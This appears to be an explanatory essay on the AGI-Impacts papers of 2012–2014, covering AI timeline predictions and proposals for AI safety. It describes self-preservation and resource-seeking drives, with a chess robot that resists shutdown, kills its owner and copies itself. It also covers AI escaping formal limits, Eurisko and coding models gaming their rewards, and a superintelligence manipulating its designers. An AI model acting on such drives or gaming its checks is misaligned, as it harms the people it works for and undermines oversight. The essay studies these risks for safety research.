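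Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim was that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, with no indication that experts added anything on timelines. One reader recalled in the online discussion of the paper that many non-experts had based their dates on what experts said. That could have made the two groups look alike, but the claim turned out to have a more basic problem.

### The misread column

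Katja Grace of AI Impacts later worked with the same database and noticed that it had no column recording who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published in May 2016, Grace explains what probably happened. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", one of several ways of reaching a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had the label, which matched their number of experts, and Sotala thought this must be the explanation. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that the finding came from an error.

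The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument went into the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they don't explain the whole resemblance. But Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AI, were also wrongly counted as non-experts.

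The 2014 journal version came out before the correction and repeats the faulty comparison. Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 26 years for the experts' predictions and 27 for the non-experts', and say there is no evidence of a difference between the two groups.

Grace did not have time to reclassify everyone and repeat the original analysis. Armstrong instead supplied figures for four groups that AI Impacts had already used:

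| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but expert opinion seems to have been divided. AGI researchers chose the nearer dates twice as often as other AI researchers. Their predictions look more like the futurists', perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The band is wider than the original 16 to 25 years, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

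The claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions does not stand, and neither does the argument that experts therefore add nothing. This doesn't mean the experts were more accurate. Both groups could be wrong, and there was no way to tell from the database which was closer.

The other conclusions hold up better because they didn't depend on who was labelled an expert. The predictions still vary widely, and few give dates near the predictor's death. There is still a preference for dates a couple of decades away, but it is weaker. Armstrong still saw it in every group except "others", but only about a quarter of the AI researchers outside the AGI group chose those dates. Shanteau's reasons for expecting poor judgement also stand, since they concern the task of predicting AI rather than these data.

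### The case studies

Armstrong and colleagues classify five predictions and try to judge each by what people knew when it was made. The earliest is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, in which the organisers asked for ten people to spend two months on making machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

Armstrong and colleagues think a sensible reader at the time should have trusted this plan. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They had split the problem into parts and had often solved hard problems by starting with simple models. Computers could already do difficult mathematics, so nobody had much reason to suspect ordinary English would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues trace the failure to informal concepts. The organisers understood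 these well enough to capture a little of them in a formal model, and assumed they could capture the rest.

This verdict may be a bit harsh on the proposal, which promised "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems. Armstrong went further in his Summit talk, saying the organisers were basically predicting AGI or something near it within a few months, which the text he and his co-authors quote does not support.

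Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who later refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's poll, attacked AI research in his 1965 paper "Alchemy and AI". He had no particular expertise in AI, yet Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient". He foresaw that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context, and he recognized a cycle in which early success led to grand claims and then to disappointment.

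Dreyfus went wrong by treating the difficulties of 1965 as limits on digital computers. He thought no one could work directly towards intelligent machines, which would eventually need non-digital hardware. Armstrong and colleagues point out that digital computers had since beaten everyone at chess and won at *Jeopardy!*. They still find the case uncomfortable, because people in 1965 had good reasons to ignore an outsider but would have been wrong to do so. To judge a non-expert's prediction, they advise imagining that someone else made it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and seeing whether it becomes more or less convincing.

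John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is an odd choice for a study of predictions. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering messages in Chinese, which he does not understand. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands nothing. He concludes that a computer could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything either. This puts no limit on what AI can do, so Armstrong and colleagues look for predictions in the intuitions behind the argument. They find three:

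- Philosophical work on how symbols get their meaning could help people design AI.
- Researchers who relied on logic and labelled symbols, the main approach in 1980, would not succeed.
- A project using brain-like components would have a better chance than one that only copied what the mind does.

They counted the first two as correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI. That supports the second, but it hardly shows that philosophy helped. They thought it too early to judge the third, which now looks wrong because the strongest AI systems of 2026 are programs running on digital chips, although their neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain. Searle could accept all this and still deny that the programs understand anything.

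The authors had many more predictions to assess from Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. They broke the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed the statements in random order. Each assessed at least ten, and one assessed them all, for a total of 531 assessments. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two years' grace.

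| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The paper adds the first two rows to get 42% correct. Armstrong and colleagues call this impressive because many of the predictions were specific, though they admit that it is hard to tell in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. Some of the gap may come from vague wording, as a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post about the results, suggests, because a charitable reader can count a vague prediction as true when a stricter one would not.

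Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his own judgement. They don't reach the same conclusion about his "Law of Accelerating Returns", which covers biological evolution as well as technology. The law fails their test of whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently, because a few different meteor impacts could have changed the timing of evolution by millions of years.

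Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* describes a follow-up on LessWrong in May 2020, in which 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements from the same book and judged more than half of them plainly false. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false and most of which concerned virtual reality. Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was right about the direction of technology but too early with the dates, which would be a more serious fault in a timeline than in a scenario.

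In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller says the five predictions turned out to be "poor, especially the optimistic ones". This is harsher than the assessment by Armstrong and colleagues, who find all the predictors overconfident but praise Dreyfus and are impressed by Kurzweil, an optimist. They also think the fifth prediction, Omohundro's on AI drives, is useful as a warning.

### Effort and insight

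Both papers distinguish problems that can be solved with "grind", meaning enough work and money, from problems that need a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Armstrong's example in his talk was the next Michael Bay blockbuster, because a studio can estimate how long it will take from how long earlier ones took. Nobody can estimate how long a new idea will take in this way.

He thought many AI predictions confused the two. A forecaster would work out when computers would match the brain in speed or number of connections, then assume that AI would follow. Moore's law might give a date for the hardware, but it leaves out how anyone would turn that hardware into a mind.

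Armstrong's example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. (Both papers date it to 1885, although Riemann published it in 1859.) He asked the audience whether anyone could guess when it would be solved. Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close, but thought any estimate would need very wide error bars.

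In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof was a huge surprise to him, even after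 AI's other mathematical results that year.

This supports Armstrong and Sotala's claim that such dates are hard to predict. It is only one case, though, and it doesn't show that human-level AI depends on a similar insight or that its date is equally unpredictable.

The proof also blurs their distinction between insight and grind. They assumed that insight came from people and that adding resources would not reliably produce it. If an AI can find new ideas given enough computing power, some problems that used to need insight may become grind. It is too early to say whether that happened here, because people don't yet understand the proof well enough to tell how much of it is insight and how much is a vast amount of routine work. The communities that certified the proof expect mathematicians to help explain its new ideas, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann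 Hypothesis*, has drafted a readable guide that still leaves thirteen statements unproved.

After the Summit talk, an audience member asked Armstrong whether more uncertainty meant expecting AI later. He said it should widen the range of predicted dates in both directions, because a crucial insight "might arrive tomorrow". His own 80% range for AGI was 5 to 100 years.

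## What did the papers in the 2014 journal issue argue?

Müller turned the AGI-Impacts papers into a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The eleven accepted papers and two keynotes were eligible. Nine of the thirteen arrived on time and passed a further review by Müller, who also checked them with plagiarism software. Most authors had written about risks, so he dropped "impacts" from the title. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, he argues that the subject deserves research even if AGI is unlikely, since anyone would get off a plane that had a 3% chance of crashing.

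All nine papers reappeared as chapters in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a book Müller edited in 2016. The book also included a chapter by Daniel Dewey on long-term strategies against the existential risk from rapidly improving AI, and a sceptical one by Mark Bishop, who thought computers would always lack some human abilities.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's keynote became *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, the first paper after the editorial. He had already published long excerpts in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro 2013) and several companion blog posts.

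He began with why people build autonomous systems. Traders and armies gain from acting faster than a human can decide, so he expected competition to remove humans from these decisions. He thought very powerful autonomous systems would follow within about a decade. That was a fairly good forecast, given that AI could complete software tasks of about three hours by 2026.

Designers will also want such systems to make consistent choices. Omohundro's example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles that cost $50,000 each. The incoming missile may have cost only a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The control system has to weigh the likely harm against the cost of intercepting, and a utility function can represent that trade-off. Economists have shown that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes behave inconsistently.

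In Omohundro's formal version, a system receives an input S and takes an action A at each of N steps. U gives the utility of a whole sequence of inputs, and P gives its probability if the system takes certain actions. The rational action is the one that makes this sum as large as possible, assuming the system also acts rationally later:

Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N)

The sum covers every sequence of inputs that could still occur. With s possible inputs, a possible actions and a horizon of N time steps, computing it directly takes about N × s^N × a^N operations. For ten inputs, ten actions and a horizon of only twenty steps, that is 2 × 10⁴¹, so real systems can only approximate rational action. Omohundro argues that sufficiently powerful systems will still show the same drives.

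He then imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its owner keeps trying, it has a reason to kill the owner, and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

The robot would also protect its utility function. If someone wanted it to play draughts as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. It might copy itself to other places so that no single accident could stop it from playing chess.

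More computing power would improve the chess robot's play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also try to use its resources more efficiently, and eventually to redesign itself. Omohundro compares such a robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess.

These drives are tendencies that other goals can override. Omohundro allows that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals, and that a defeated one might prefer a partial change to destruction. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) also argue, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, that an AGI might change its utility function to get better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail, if other agents could at least partly observe the function.

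### Proof and scaffolding

Omohundro's remedy starts with formal methods, which prove mathematically what a program will do. Engineers would model the hardware and programming environment, then prove that the AI stays within certain limits. An early system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down reliably under specified conditions. It could improve itself only in ways that preserved those limits.

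A proof about a system is reliable only if the model it uses is accurate. Omohundro cites an attack in which one virtual machine stole a decryption key from another on the same computer, using traces in a shared cache, although the two machines were separate in theory. An AI that wanted to escape its limits would look for similar gaps between the model and reality, so he wants its goals to favour obeying the limits, in addition to an outside proof that it will. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit in memory, so he thinks engineers can only prove that a physical system is very unlikely to fail.

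The term "scaffolding" comes from building stone arches. A half-built arch falls down, so builders support it with a wooden frame until it can stand on its own. Similarly, people would use limited, provably safe AI to model human values and to prove the safety of a somewhat less limited successor, which would then help build the next system.

The plan works only if everyone follows these steps or someone stops those who don't. Omohundro admits that a harmful system could use its resources more efficiently than a safe one because it would not have to obey the safety limits, so a safe system would need more resources to keep up. He thinks this suggests a need for pervasive surveillance to catch harmful systems early, though AI might be able to look for specified dangers while keeping everything else private.

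The strongest systems of 2026 are instead large neural networks whose workings researchers only partly understand, so it is hard even to state the property that a proof should establish.

The publisher's press release for the paper was titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, and Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, reported that the article had become the journal's most downloaded ever. He noted that most of the media coverage was about the dangers, though some discussed his safety proposals.

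### How likely are the drives?

Armstrong and colleagues examine Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives as the last of five famous predictions. They separate the claim that an AI of ordinary design could develop these drives from the claim that it very probably would. They think the paper gives strong evidence for the weaker claim, because each step, from self-improvement to acquiring resources, helps the AI achieve the goal it already has.

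The stronger claim needs further assumptions:

- Superintelligent AIs would have different motives from many humans, or those humans would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent. Many people turn down powerful careers, and some avoid becoming more rational.
- For an AI that does not yet maximise a utility function, the benefits of starting to do so outweigh the dangers.
- AIs with utility functions are similar enough for general claims to apply to nearly all of them. This might be so if their goals are much simpler than human morality.
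- The drives would be strong enough for an AI to sacrifice anything else to its goals.

The second assumption concerns a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit an agent whose decisions don't maximise expected utility, making it predictably lose something and gain nothing. But people don't maximise expected utility, and they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An AI might accept small losses of this kind. It might also fear that turning itself into a maximiser would permanently destroy something it valued but had failed to include in its utility function.

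Omohundro partly answers this in his 2014 paper. Armstrong and colleagues say the pressure to become rational is greatest where rivals will exploit any weakness, and Omohundro expects AI to develop in such places, including markets and war. The designers he describes also build the system to be approximately rational from the start, so it does not have to choose to become rational. But he says less about the other assumptions, and his chess robot has an unusually simple goal.

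Armstrong and colleagues still consider the argument useful. Economists use supply and demand curves even though real buyers are more complicated, and a designer could likewise use Omohundro's agent as a simple model and explain why a particular AI would behave differently. Armstrong and colleagues add that critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and that people worried about AI had found a flaw in each one. This is a reason to distrust quick fixes, but it doesn't show that the stronger claim is true.

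### Agents that cheat their own goals

Omohundro worried about machines that pursue a goal too well, while Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, considered machines that collect the reward without doing the task. This is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats kept pressing a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains, ignoring food and water until they died.

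Yampolskiy's two examples from real machines come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries and revise its own rules. One night it rated making no errors as highly as making discoveries, so it did nothing until morning. Another time, a rule found other rules with high ratings and listed itself as one of their sources, which earned it a very high rating without contributing anything.

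Lenat's solution was to put the code that judged success where Eurisko could not change it. Yampolskiy thinks this works for weak systems, but that a superintelligent system could break the protection or manipulate its designers. He also warns that an agent that learns its utility function, as Dewey had proposed, may learn to value the wrong thing. Hibbard's idea of tying utility to the real world seems sound to him, but he says it is not obvious how to do it.

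Many researchers believed that a sufficiently intelligent agent would choose not to wirehead, because it would judge any change to itself by its present goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Yampolskiy replies that Gandhi knows what the pill does, while a real agent has to predict the effects of a change and will sometimes be wrong. Even if the agent judged such changes correctly 99% of the time, he argues, it would go wrong almost as soon as someone turned it on, because it makes trillions of decisions a second.

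The calculation is too quick, because few of those trillions of decisions would be about changing the agent's goals, and the agent could check the important ones more carefully. But his broader point seems right that an agent's wish to keep its goals doesn't guarantee that it can.

Researchers have since seen a related problem in models trained by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Some coding models have learned to earn reward by writing programs that pass the grading tests without doing the assigned task. This is milder than wireheading because the models weren't changing their own reward.

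Yampolskiy also discusses orders that a machine takes too literally. A machine told to make all people happy could kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain. He suggests that a language without ambiguity might help, but concedes a hostile machine could still pick the worst action that fits the words. Even a helpful machine would need common sense, which he thinks a superintelligence might lack. Language models have since become quite good at inferring what people mean, so this worry looks less pressing than wireheading.

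### Keeping goals and learning them

Ben Goertzel's paper describes GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, a design that can be built around many kinds of AI. One part searches for better versions of the program that runs the system. Other parts estimate how well each candidate would serve the original goals, and GOLEM installs one that is expected to do better. The goals and the parts that check candidates stay fixed. Goertzel argues informally that such a system may keep benevolent goals while it becomes much more intelligent.

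GOLEM is only as reliable as its predictions, so Yampolskiy's point about mistaken self-modification applies to it too. A system that can act on the outside world might also find a way to alter its fixed parts. If the original goals are bad, GOLEM will preserve them.

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, try to give the AI good goals in the first place. They treat a new AI as an infant that learns values from humans or other "mature" agents. Rewards help it learn which states of the world are good, and it then pursues those states even when the rewards stop. Hibbard had wanted the AI to finish learning before it acted. Potapov and Rodionov think this is impossible, partly because new people with unknown values keep being born. They also think it is unnecessary, because an infant AI knows too little about the world to form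 dangerous plans.

They tested the idea in small simulated worlds with ten levels of five states each. The agent got a random everyday reward between 0 and 1 for each move, and one bad action carried a "social" penalty of 100. After a training period, the experimenters turned off the penalty and reshuffled the everyday rewards. The agent kept a frozen copy of the values it had learned and used it in the following update:

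Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + (1 − γ)γₘQ′(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of future reward from taking action a in state s, and r is the reward it has just received. The next state and action are s′ and a′. Q′ is the frozen copy. α sets how fast the agent learns, γ discounts later rewards, and γₘ sets how much the old lessons count.

| Share of bad states | First world | Second world | Third world |
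|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty stays on | 2.1% | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Penalty off, no frozen values | 30.2% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| Penalty off, frozen values kept | 2.1% | 8.9% | 2.1% |

In another experiment, the agent had to infer what a second agent wanted. The first agent repeated an action in a state for a while and counted how often that state came up again. It took frequent returns as a sign that the second agent liked the action. The second agent ended up with almost as much reward as when the first agent could see the second's rewards directly.

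The results show that an agent can remember a lesson after the teacher leaves, but the lesson was simple and the danger was the same one the agent had met in training. A powerful AI would face situations its teachers had never imagined, and it would copy the faults of the agents it learned from. Potapov and Rodionov admit that they can't prove the method safe, and they leave open what counts as an agent and how to combine different agents' values. They also wonder whether an AI might treat the universe as an agent and adopt its goals.

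Everitt and Hutter later developed a similar idea in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent also treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, and they restrict its actions so that it has no incentive to wirehead.

### A proof of morality

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) hopes for a mathematical guarantee that an AI will not behave immorally, whatever its utility function is. The guarantee would be like the proof that no machine, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass.

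He relies on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which runs roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, which I consider good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to act at all, so I must consider them necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. Other agents with purposes have the same right, so I must respect their freedom and well-being as well as my own.

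If this is correct, an agent that denies others their rights contradicts itself. Bostrom had argued that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Kornai says a valid proof would override that claim for every AI able to understand the proof.

Many philosophers reject Gewirth's conclusion. Kai Nielsen thought it "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find the mistake. Step 4 is an obvious candidate, since an amoral agent could insist on its own rights and nobody else's. Gewirth answers this objection, but his full argument takes 380 pages, so Kornai proposes turning it into a formal proof that a computer can check.

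He wants no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best measurements in physics are accurate to about one part in 10¹², so he thinks no physical safeguard could come close. Mathematicians make mistakes too, so he wants a short, simple proof. A computer-checked proof of one theorem about finite groups had recently taken fifteen people, many of them part-time, six years and about 170,000 lines. Mathematicians have since used AI to write much longer computer-checked proofs, so length is less of an obstacle now. It is still difficult to translate words such as "freedom" and "right" into logic without losing what made the argument convincing.

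The argument's main weakness is its comparison with geometry, because squaring the circle is impossible, while people violate each other's rights every day. Even a perfect proof would show only that an AI *ought* to respect us. Kornai recognises part of this problem, noting that people often live with contradictions and that an AI might refuse to be rational. It might also fail to see humans as agents with purposes, just as people rarely see goldfish that way.

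In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Brundage accepts that building moral principles or moral learning into AI could make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but he argues that it can't guarantee it. People disagree about ethics, computers have limited time to work out what to do, and the world is too complicated for them to foresee every consequence. He adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. Kornai avoids some of these objections by asking only for a minimal rule against catastrophe, but an AI would still have to apply that rule in a complicated world.

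### General AI and emulated brains

Ted Goertzel, a sociologist and Ben's father, wrote that most of AI's successes had come from narrow AI, built for one kind of task. He expected further progress to depend increasingly on more general AI for at least the next decade, and more likely for 25 years. The first decade fits his forecast well, since general-purpose language models now do many jobs that once needed separate programs.

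Sandberg asks how people should treat brain emulations. Researchers would probably emulate animals before humans, and nobody knows whether a simulated mouse could suffer. Sandberg proposes assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. A researcher would then need as good a reason to hurt the simulated mouse as to hurt a real one. This cautious rule could restrict harmless research if emulations turn out to feel nothing.

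### Müller's doubts

In his editorial, Müller questioned whether rigorous work on these risks was possible. Nobody knew what form general AI would take, when it would arrive or how fast it would improve. The AI of 2014 did little to narrow the possibilities, and humans might be unable to understand a superintelligence. He feared the field could end up looking more like theology than science, though he thought cautious progress was better than nothing.

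This doubt is weaker in 2026, because researchers can now run experiments on capable models. It still applies to systems far more capable than humans, which were the main subject of several of these papers.

Müller also doubts that superintelligence would be an agent with goals. People who plan to make it friendly, confine it or trust its good nature all tend to assume that it would be, "rather like us". He thinks it might have no individuality or goals, perhaps because it has no body, desires or conscious experience. Companies now build AI agents that carry out long tasks, so he was probably too doubtful about agency in the practical sense. But following an instruction for a few hours is quite different from having a lasting goal like the chess robot's.

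He suspects that having real goals, rather than just a technical utility function, may require the ability to feel pleasure and pain. If so, people would have moral duties towards any AI with real goals, and those duties could conflict with the need to control it.
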